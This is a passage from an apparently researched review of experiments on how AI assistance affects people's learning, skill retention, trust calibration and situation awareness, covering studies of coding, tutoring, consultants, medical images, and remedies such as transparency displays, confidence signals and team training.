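| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. These scores do not show that asking for explanations protects learning. They compare the better half of the AI users with everyone who worked without AI, and the better half of the developers without AI must also have scored above their group's average. The developers also chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

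### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and one group could ask an AI that had been given the solutions. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. Each took about 15 minutes. These were the results on the last three problems:

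| | People analysed | Solved: after AI, never had AI | Skipped: after AI, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve that many if they had the AI. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost six people and the other group had lost 43. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

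People who had used AI solved fewer problems partly because they gave up on more of them, but they also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted. In the second experiment, this share was about 79%, compared with 83% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once the AI was gone, and people may try harder at work.

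In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. As with the developers, this does not prove that hints are better, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who had no access. Neither of these groups had used AI, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps ability or determination.

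It is also unclear how much these experiments measured learning. Most adults have met fractions before, so working on 12 problems without AI may have refreshed an old skill or kept people in the habit of trying.

### Better work without more knowledge

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which management consultants attempted data science tasks outside their usual work. The researchers randomly assigned them to train for 20 minutes with either ordinary online resources or ChatGPT, which they could then use on the tasks. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

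Afterwards, the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it knew more. The consultants who used ChatGPT had completed harder work than they could have done alone, apparently without learning how to do it. They were also worse than the others at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, so using it had not improved their trust calibration.

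The comparison group practised the same tasks, so this result means ChatGPT users learned no more than other people who practised. The abstract gives the sample as 573 consultants, but the paper also mentions 986 participants, and only 487 had their work scored. If many people dropped out, and the kinds of people who did so differed between the two groups, the results could be misleading.

An experiment with logic puzzles found that AI hints reduced learning only slightly, if at all. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people use clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first and again at the end. In between, the researchers randomly assigned them to get no AI help, cheap AI hints or more expensive ones. Each hint revealed where one object belonged and cost a fraction of a point, which reduced the person's bonus.

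People in all three groups tended to improve. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. The difference between cheap hints and no AI was not statistically significant, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. But people who had worked with cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI.

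Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for a hint. People with a larger share improved more, while the number of hints they asked for made no difference. The researchers randomised the price of hints but not how long people worked before asking for one, so this result too may partly reflect differences between the people.

People who do better with an AI's help can do worse without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game in which players with AI help finished with an average of 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. The players who had received help had no reliable advantage when they later played alone, and those who had done better with the AI tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.31). The players who had received help still rated their success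 in the unaided game higher than players who had never had help rated theirs.

Other experiments found no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance while they used it, but they neither lost nor gained skill afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants had to find the cause of a problem and later answer questions about it without AI. Those with less education did modestly better on these questions if they had used AI earlier, and nobody seemed to do worse.

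### People who learned more with an AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. In half of the computer rooms, chosen at random, students could use AI and had ChatGPT open on every computer. The students worked under supervision, then took a short test without AI. About a week later, nearly all of them returned for a second test and another essay, again without AI.

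Students in the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, even though they wrote them without help.

The gain of 5.1 points is modest, about half a question on a ten-question test. Cheating may explain part of the first result, because students in the AI rooms were more likely to break the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the gain. Cheating could not easily explain why these students were still ahead a week later.

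The students spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, but they did less writing and more reading and searching. This may be why they learned more. They could not leave early, so the time they saved on writing was free for studying. At work or at home, people who finish early may do something else, and Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not hold there.

They also used the chat logs to separate students who mainly had ChatGPT explain things from those who mainly had it write for them. The second group wrote much better essays with AI but no better ones a week later. On the later test, the estimated gains were 0.29 standard deviations for the first group and 0.19 for the second. Neither figure is statistically significant, so the test results are weak evidence that one way of using ChatGPT taught students more than the other.

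It is unclear whether AI helps strong or weak learners more. The weakest students gained almost nothing from access to AI, but in the experiment on finding the cause of a problem, less-educated participants benefited most.

People have also learned from AI by seeing good examples. According to Contractor and Reyes, an experiment by Lira and colleagues found that people's ability to write cover letters had improved by 0.41 standard deviations a day after they practised with an AI that showed them examples of better letters. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people and found that those who received maths hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The hints were prepared for each problem, and learners could not ask a chatbot to solve it for them.

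Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-service workers who received suggestions from an AI. The workers resolved about 15% more issues and kept some of their gains when the AI was unavailable. They still dealt with the customers themselves and could see how people responded to a suggestion. Unlike most of the other studies, this one followed people doing their own jobs, although it was not a randomised trial.

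### Learning from AI in games

Players of Go and chess have improved by studying the moves that AI programs recommend. They usually study these before or after a game and choose their own moves during it, so each game tests what they can do without the AI and gives them immediate feedback. A consultant who can keep using ChatGPT may never be tested in this way.

The kind of advice matters in chess too. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention. A player who is told only that a position is critical still has to find the move.

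Programming contests can also test what people have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that does not enforce restrictions on AI. Programmers who use AI to practise more effectively can produce the same work there as those who use it to avoid practising. The study linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise participants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting programmers who used AI to practise more effectively and excluding those who used it to avoid practising. But the study is observational, and the people who qualified may have been more talented or determined regardless of how they used AI.

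### What separates loss from gain?

The main trials all randomly assigned people's access to AI, so they are good evidence of what access did in each setting. The last column shows how much better or worse people later did without AI than those who had never had it, in standard deviations:

| Trial | What the AI provided | When people took the test | Effect on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Answers, often wrong | Same session | −0.19 |
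| Bastani and colleagues | Hints | Same session | About none |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers or hints | Immediately | −0.45, −0.20 and −0.42 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Help with data science | After the tasks | No gain found |
| Wu and colleagues | Parts of the answer | Same session | Equal accuracy, but slower with cheap hints |
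| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or text | Same session and a week later | +0.27 both times |

When Contractor and Reyes combined their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, they found that AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. However, many of those experiments tested AI tutors designed for teaching, while people at work mostly use AI to get the work done.

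The losses tended to occur when the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains when it acted more like a coach. This fits the idea that people need to make an effort to learn. But the trials randomised access to AI rather than how people used it, so they provide only weak evidence that asking for explanations causes people to learn more. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor provides stronger evidence because Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to one or the other, though it can't separate the effect of hints from that of accuracy. The ideal experiment would give two groups equally accurate AI systems, one of which refuses to give answers.

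People's goals may matter as much as the help the AI offered. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to work as fast as possible and paid them a fixed amount. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a good reason to copy the answers. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a prize-draw ticket for every correct test answer. An employee with a deadline has goals closer to those of the developers than to those of Contractor and Reyes's students.

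Feedback helps only if people make their own attempts. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution when they got a problem wrong, so someone who copied right answers from an AI would never see a correction. Wu and colleagues showed the solution to every puzzle, which gave people who had used hints another chance to learn. This may explain why hint users stayed as accurate as everyone else.

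The delay before the test could also affect the results. Most of the losses appeared in immediate tests, which cannot separate lost learning from annoyance or a brief change in habits. Contractor and Reyes know of only two other studies that measured what people retained, and both found gains. But delayed tests do not always find gains. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework had a lasting loss.

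All of these explanations come from comparing a few studies that differed in many ways at once. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the type of learning task, the length of the study and the AI platform did not significantly change AI's effect on learning. This is a reason to doubt any simple rule about which tasks are safe to do with AI.

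### When the AI does its own share of the work

Most of these chatbots waited for questions, while an AI team member does part of the work itself. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small game website with either a coding agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended the website, with only the chatbot available to everyone for the extension.

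Students with the agent built a better website in less time, but their understanding of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Although they began the extension with better code, they did not do much better on it than the other group. Both groups had used AI, so the experiment shows what people lose when they review code instead of writing it. That loss is probably smaller than the full difference between using an agent and working alone.

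Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without reviewing them. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and even they understood their code less well than the average student who used the chatbot. Unlike the pupils in Turkey, students who used the agent recognised that they understood less. They still preferred the agent, and one explained, "I didn't have to think at all."

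Understanding one program is different from learning to program, and a student could forget how this website works without losing any general skill. But people who have to correct or take over an AI's work need to understand that particular work.

Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with chatbots, because thinking of a question makes people consider the problem. An AI team member that acts without being asked could also remove this step. It might fix a fault before a new developer knows about it, so she would have no chance to ask why it happened.

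On the other hand, team members do not all need the same skills. A navigator in the drone experiments could do her job well without learning to fly, and would need to fly only if she had to take over from the pilot. People can also learn from a teammate's example. Those who worked with the human expert pilot apparently learned to coordinate, and an AI that communicated as well might have the same effect. However, the navigators learned to do their own job better and did not learn the pilot's.

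Of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 37% described using AI to do work they could not do before, and developers also reported learning new skills with it. They may be right, but the consultants who used ChatGPT also did work they could not do before, and showed no gain in knowledge when they had to answer questions without it.

An AI team member could also take over the tasks beginners usually learn from. If a software team gives every simple bug to its AI, customers get fixes sooner, but a new developer has only difficult bugs to start on. None of these experiments could detect that loss, because the researchers gave every participant a suitable task to practise.

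## How do trust, awareness and skill affect one another over time?

In theory, too much trust in an AI can start a loop: people watch it less, lose track of what it is doing, lose skill, and become worse at noticing its mistakes. Some evidence supports most of these steps, but nobody appears to have followed the same people through all of them. The loop may stop or reverse if people find out about the AI's mistakes quickly.

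### The proposed loop

Suppose Hana is an accountant whose AI teammate matches invoices to payments. It is usually right, so she stops opening the invoices, and after a while she no longer knows which suppliers are in dispute. A year later she is out of practice at spotting a suspicious invoice. When the AI approves a false one, she looks at it and sees nothing wrong, so she keeps trusting the AI.

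*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the dangers of AI at work, describes much of this sequence as something that could happen. The evidence differs from step to step:

| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher trust reduces monitoring | Experimental for the AI's reliability, correlational for trust itself |
| Less monitoring lowers awareness | Experimental, but indirect and mixed |
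| Less involvement weakens skill | Experimental for beginners, observational for experts, with conflicting results for both |
| Weaker skill makes the AI's errors harder to judge | Mostly theoretical, with a little correlational evidence |
| Missed errors keep trust high | Theoretical |

In experiments, people look at their gauges less when an alarm is more reliable. This is probably partly because they trust the alarm more, but the researchers varied only its reliability and did not vary trust separately. A better test of trust's effect would give two groups different accounts of the same AI's record and measure how closely each group watched the AI.

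People who don't look at something perceive less of it, almost by definition. But most of the relevant experiments varied how much the automation did, not how closely people watched it, and awareness fell in only some of them.

The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experts lose skill, and beginners learned less with an AI in some trials and more in others.

There is little direct evidence that weaker skill leads people to miss more errors, though the link seems obvious. Weak trivia teams tended to over-rely on their AI agents, but they may have differed from strong teams in other ways. Skill also helps people catch errors only if they use it.

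Guo and Yang's model of trust suggests how missed errors could complete the loop. In the earlier example, Maya's trust settles at 78% if the AI is right 90% of the time and she notices every failure. If she notices only half of the failures, the AI seems to her to be right 95% of the time. Using the same weights, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, her trust settles at

0.95 × 20 ÷ (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 50) = 88%

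Her trust is ten points higher, although the AI is no better. Guo and Yang did not test this case.

### Do people notice their own decline?

Hana might break out of the loop if she realised that she was losing her skill, but *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that people in her position may not notice. Someone who does a task with an AI every day and gets good results has no obvious reason to think that her judgment is getting worse, whereas someone who has stopped doing the task knows that she is out of practice. A surgeon, for example, may take a run of successful operations as proof of skill and not consider how they would have gone without the AI. Learners may likewise think they understand a task better than they do.

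This argument is theoretical, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Later experiments have tested how well people judge their own performance, but not whether they notice a decline.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024; journal version 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Those with AI had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and everyone later estimated how many they had solved. In the second experiment, the researchers added a group without AI and promised extra money for accurate estimates.

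| | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people with AI scored higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so there was no evidence that AI made people worse at judging themselves. AI users seemed more biased in the first experiment, but Fernandes and colleagues compared them with people from an earlier study by other researchers.

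These estimates also covered what people had achieved with ChatGPT, rather than their own ability. In the first experiment, participants guessed that they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, and their guesses were almost the same before and after the session, so working with ChatGPT for 40 minutes had apparently not inflated their opinion of their own ability.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. The paper presents this as a striking result, but participants rated their own knowledge, so the correlation may well reflect a general tendency to overrate oneself.

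The university's article also suggests that people who paste in a question and accept the answer get few clues about how well they are doing. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly suggests that fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people check their thinking. This explanation is plausible, but people without AI also overestimated their scores, even though they had plenty of difficulty.

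In a more recent experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. On average, they slightly underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the four groups that had used it. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Whether people misjudge themselves after using AI seems to depend on the task. Pupils in Turkey did not realise they had learned less, but computer science students who used a coding agent knew they understood less of their code. All of these studies were short. To test Macnamara and colleagues' argument properly, researchers would have to ask professionals to predict how well they would perform without AI, test them, and repeat both steps after they had worked with an AI for months.

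### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it, such as writing a report or looking up a law. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it and in their own ability to do it alone. They also said whether they had thought critically, answering yes for 59% of the tasks.

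People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely to when they were more confident in themselves. This fits the loop, since we would expect someone who has lost skill and trusts the AI more to check its work less.

Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. They asked about confidence and critical thinking at the same time, so thinking less critically could lead to more confidence, rather than the reverse. A worker who never checks the AI's answers finds no mistakes and may become more confident in it. The task could also explain both answers. If someone asks an AI to correct the spelling in an email, she has good reason to be confident in it and little to think critically about. Lee and colleagues accounted for the broad type of task, but tasks of the same type can still vary greatly in difficulty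 and importance.

The answers are also self-reports. Some participants confused putting less effort into the task with putting less into critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's output. People who check the AI's work out of habit may not remember that checking as critical thinking. The survey shows that confidence in AI and reported critical thinking are related in ordinary office work, but it doesn't show that trusting an AI makes people think less critically.

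### What remains after the AI is gone

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, October 2026) examines four earlier studies that tested people after they had worked with an AI, and compares each group with people who had a different experience.

In the study most relevant to the loop, Vicente and colleagues had 86 medical students classify images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was right about most images but always wrong about one kind. Everyone then worked alone. On the kind of image the AI had got wrong, students who had used it made errors 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. The bias also carried over to ambiguous images they had not seen before, where they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. On the remaining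 images they did slightly better, making almost no errors, while the others made errors 2% of the time.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "mis-skilling", or acquiring a distorted skill by absorbing an AI's mistakes. It could be worse for the loop than ordinary skill decay, because a person who has learned the AI's mistakes will confidently agree with them, while someone who has only lost skill may be unsure whether the AI is right. However, the students worked alone in the final phase, so the experiment did not test whether they would miss the AI's errors when checking its work.

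Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed the trial of maths tutors in Turkey, and their result weakens the case for harm. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 percentage points lower in the exam than those without AI. But the trial's researchers had assigned whole classrooms to the tutors, and only 44 classrooms took part. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval runs from −12.4 to +1.5 points. The best estimate is still a loss, but there may have been none. The large gains during practice remain clear.

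An AI conversation can also have effects that last for months. Corbett and Tangen studied 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, and others had a neutral chat with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group than in the second immediately afterwards, and 20.8 points lower two months later. The gap shrank mostly because belief fell by 9.8 points in the neutral-chat group. It rose by only 6.0 points in the group the AI had tried to correct. A study of skill loss could likewise misjudge how much of an effect had worn off if it did not keep testing its comparison group.

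Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues chose these studies to illustrate their framework, so the results do not show how common such effects are. Each study measured something different, and none followed trust, awareness and skill in the same people, so the analysis does not test the loop among them. It is, however, good evidence that working with an AI can change what people do later without it.

### When lost skill cancels out a better AI

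Even if people do become worse at catching an AI's errors, the final results may improve because the AI makes fewer of them. The number of errors that get through is

errors the AI makes × (1 − share the person catches)

Suppose Rosa checks 1,000 insurance claims that an AI has assessed. At first, the AI gets 50 wrong and she catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. Two years later, a better version gets only 20 wrong, but Rosa has lost skill and catches 40%, so 12 get through, two more than before.

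The improvement is cancelled exactly when 20 × (1 − share caught) = 10, which gives a share of 50%. If Rosa still caught more than half of the errors, the company would be better off than before. A larger improvement in the AI would also outweigh her lost skill:

| | AI errors in 1,000 claims | Share Rosa catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better AI, less skill | 20 | 40% | 12 |
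| Better AI, break-even point | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Much better AI, less skill | 10 | 40% | 6 |

If the AI made fewer than 10 errors, the results would be better than they were at first, even if Rosa caught none. Where AI systems are improving quickly, this is the strongest reason not to worry about the loop. But the calculation covers only claims that the AI assesses. If the AI is unavailable for a week, Rosa has to assess claims herself, and her lost skill matters much more.

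A falling catch rate doesn't prove that Rosa has lost skill, either. Suppose the original 50 errors included 40 easy ones, which she always caught, and 10 subtle ones, which she always missed. If the new version eliminates 30 of the easy ones, she will catch 10 of the remaining 20 errors, or 50% instead of 80%, although her skill is unchanged. To find out whether her skill has changed, the company would have to test her on equally difficult errors each time.

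### When the loop settles or reverses

The loop depends on people not finding out about the AI's mistakes. If Maya hears about every failure, including those she missed, her trust does not rise by the extra ten points. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe a software developer who relies on an AI assistant until it gives her wrong code. She then checks its work more carefully until it has proved reliable again. This example is illustrative, not data, but it fits the experiments in which people trusted an AI less after seeing it fail.

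How well this works depends on the job. A developer may see a program crash within seconds, but a recruiter who follows an AI's advice to reject someone will probably never learn whether the applicant would have done well.

Immediate feedback might also protect skill. In another study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, Cabitza and Vicente had medical students make simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. One group learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right. When the students later worked alone, this group correctly diagnosed 55.8% of the cases that depended on a hidden rule, compared with 48.0% for students who had received only advice and 46.2% for students who had also seen the AI's confidence.

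This is weaker support than it looks. The right answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive", so the feedback group may just have become more inclined to give that answer. That group did worse on the cases with known rules, and the three groups were about equally accurate overall. The researchers also assigned students to groups by birth month instead of at random.

Watching an AI less does not always start a decline. The National Academies' committee notes that it can make sense to rely on an AI that is worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important. Hana may use the time she saves on invoices to talk to suppliers, and so learn about disputes sooner. The committee also cites work showing that calibrating trust makes no difference when a person and an AI tend to succeed and fail at the same things, because neither can correct the other. The medical students who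 had picked up the AI's bias were starting to fail at the same things as the AI.

Trust and skill probably also recover at different speeds. Macnamara and colleagues note that taking the automation away would end complacency but would not restore lost skill. One bad mistake by the AI can make Hana open every invoice again the next morning. If she has relied on the AI for only a few weeks, that may be enough to end the loop. After several years of relying on it, she may look at every invoice and still not recognise a false one.

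## What helps people keep calibrated trust, awareness and skill?

An AI that asks for help when it is likely to be wrong can lead people to rely on it more sensibly, and short training in exchanging information can help a team cope with the AI's failures. Explanations help mainly when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Most of the experiments lasted less than a day, so they provide little evidence about skill. Nearly every remedy takes time or attention, or reduces the AI's benefit.

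### Showing actions, reasons and forecasts

*Transparency* is how far an AI shows its current actions, reasons, confidence and expected results. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), to match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An AI pilot in the drone task could provide all three:

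| Level | What the AI shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | It is climbing to 3,000 feet for the next target |
| 2 | Reasons | The photographer needs 3,000 feet, and the limit here is 3,500 |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | It will probably be at 3,000 feet in two minutes, but wind may delay it |

If the photographer actually needs 2,000 feet, she can tell from the reason that the pilot has misunderstood her, and from the forecast how long she has to correct the misunderstanding.

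In a test of this model, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct unmanned vehicles with the help of an AI that recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People made better decisions and trusted the AI more when it explained its reasons. Both effects grew when it also gave forecasts and its uncertainty. People took no longer and reported no more workload.

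These conditions suited transparency because people could compare the AI's reasons with other information, and the AI was wrong often enough that its reasons were worth reading. If it were wrong only once in 1,000 missions, people might soon stop reading them.

### A test with Army aviators

Vogl and colleagues tested transparency together with *handoffs*, in which a task passes between a person and the automation. In their study, 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated how busy each aviator was and chose a task to automate when the estimate was too high, or one to give back when it was too low.

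With *voluntary* handoffs, the software suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With *forced* handoffs, the software made the change and the aviator could not overrule it. The *opaque* display had only the switches, while the *transparent* display also had a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds for a change and some settings the aviator could adjust. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

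Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35), although they had expected it to do the opposite. η² measures effect size from 0 to 1, and .35 is large. They also conclude that aviators had better situation awareness with the opaque display (p = .005, η² = .29) and that the type of display did not significantly affect trust (p = .098). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default.

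The study's own averages contradict much of this. The researchers had reversed the sign of some scores for their analysis. With the original signs, the averages are:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
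| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time spent on the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The workload result combines ten measures. Only two of them, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one. Aviators rated their workload about the same with either display. Unless the table is wrong, the transparent display helped. The reversed signs may have caused the confusion about the direction of the effect.

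The results for awareness are mixed. Aviators understood the situation better with the opaque display, but with the transparent one they were much better at predicting what would happen next, although the study's summary states the opposite.

The evidence is better for voluntary handoffs, which improved comprehension (p < .001) and the radio score. But one comprehension question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember a handoff they started themselves. Aviators also did worse on perception questions with voluntary handoffs (0.56, compared with 0.64).

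Handoffs affected the combined measure of trust (p = .002, η² = .34), mainly because aviators kept watching the fuel task more closely after a forced handoff. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better-calibrated trust, but they set the automation to score about 80% on most tasks in every condition, so aviators had no difference in reliability to respond to. Watching such imperfect automation less could also be complacency. Scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

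The experiment is reasonable evidence for letting people decide when to hand over a task, at least when they have time to decide, but poor evidence for hiding what the automation is doing.

### An AI that knows when it may be wrong

An AI's stated confidence helps people decide which answers to check only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If the AI states 90% confidence in both cases, the figure doesn't help them choose.

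*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. Both were right 80% of the time. One used the probability it gave its own answer as its confidence, although such probabilities are often high for wrong answers too. The other had a second program trained to predict whether the classifier was right.

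For each of 50 pictures, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in and label the picture. These are the averages for the first eight participants, each of whom worked with both classifiers:

| | Ordinary confidence | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times people stepped in needlessly (of 40) | 9.37 | 4.1 |
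| Over-reliance | 48% | 24% |
| Under-reliance | 23% | 10% |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants also reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with learned confidence, and about 52% more in a second round with eight participants. The better evidence of calibration is that people made only about half as many mistakes of each kind with this classifier. Higher trust alone would not show better calibration, since the two classifiers were equally accurate.

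The requests for help probably caused this, because participants saw the confidence score only after deciding whether to step in. Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues in which showing people a classifier's ordinary confidence did not increase trust.

The study was small, and all the participants were engineers and scientists from the laboratory that ran it. They could also recognise a cat or a ship at a glance, whereas someone reviewing an AI's code may need an hour to respond to a request for help and may still miss the mistake.

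### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's results. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong, but did not improve their results further.

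Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI if they make its answers quicker to check. Vasconcelos's argument that over-reliance is a strategic choice is based on experiments in which people solved mazes and a simulated AI suggested the exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

An explanation helps people judge an AI's answer when it gives them something to check. If an AI reports a broken wrist and marks a thin line on one bone, a doctor can look at the line and decide whether it is a crack or a shadow. She has nothing new to check if the AI adds only that the scan shows "features consistent with a fracture". That vague explanation may still sound more expert, so people's opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of its value. Researchers need to test whether explanations help people reject more wrong answers without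 also rejecting more right ones.

### Training the team

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of short training in the Arizona State drone task. Each of the 30 teams had two participants and an experimenter posing as an AI pilot. Ten teams received coordination training, ten calibration training and ten ordinary training. All the teams then flew five missions, with two failures in each of the last four.

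Coordination training relied mainly on the pilot's example. During a 40-minute practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting the information needed for a photo. The researchers hoped the humans would pick up this habit through entrainment.

Calibration training lowered people's expectations of the AI. They read on slides that it was "still in development" and made mistakes. In the practice mission, the AI responded slowly, and a researcher advised them to resend their message.

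| Compared with ordinary training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information sent for each request | More | No clear difference |
| Speed and success at targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Recovery from the AI pilot's failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Recovery from equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Final trust in the pilot, single question | No clear difference | Higher |
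| Trust in the pilot, eight questions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the AI's failures. They suggest that coordination training did not help with equipment failures as expected because it rehearsed only the usual sequence of messages. If the photographer's link to the pilot breaks, the team has to find a new route, such as sending messages through the navigator. When the AI pilot misunderstands, teammates mostly have to keep sending it the right information, which is closer to what they had practised.

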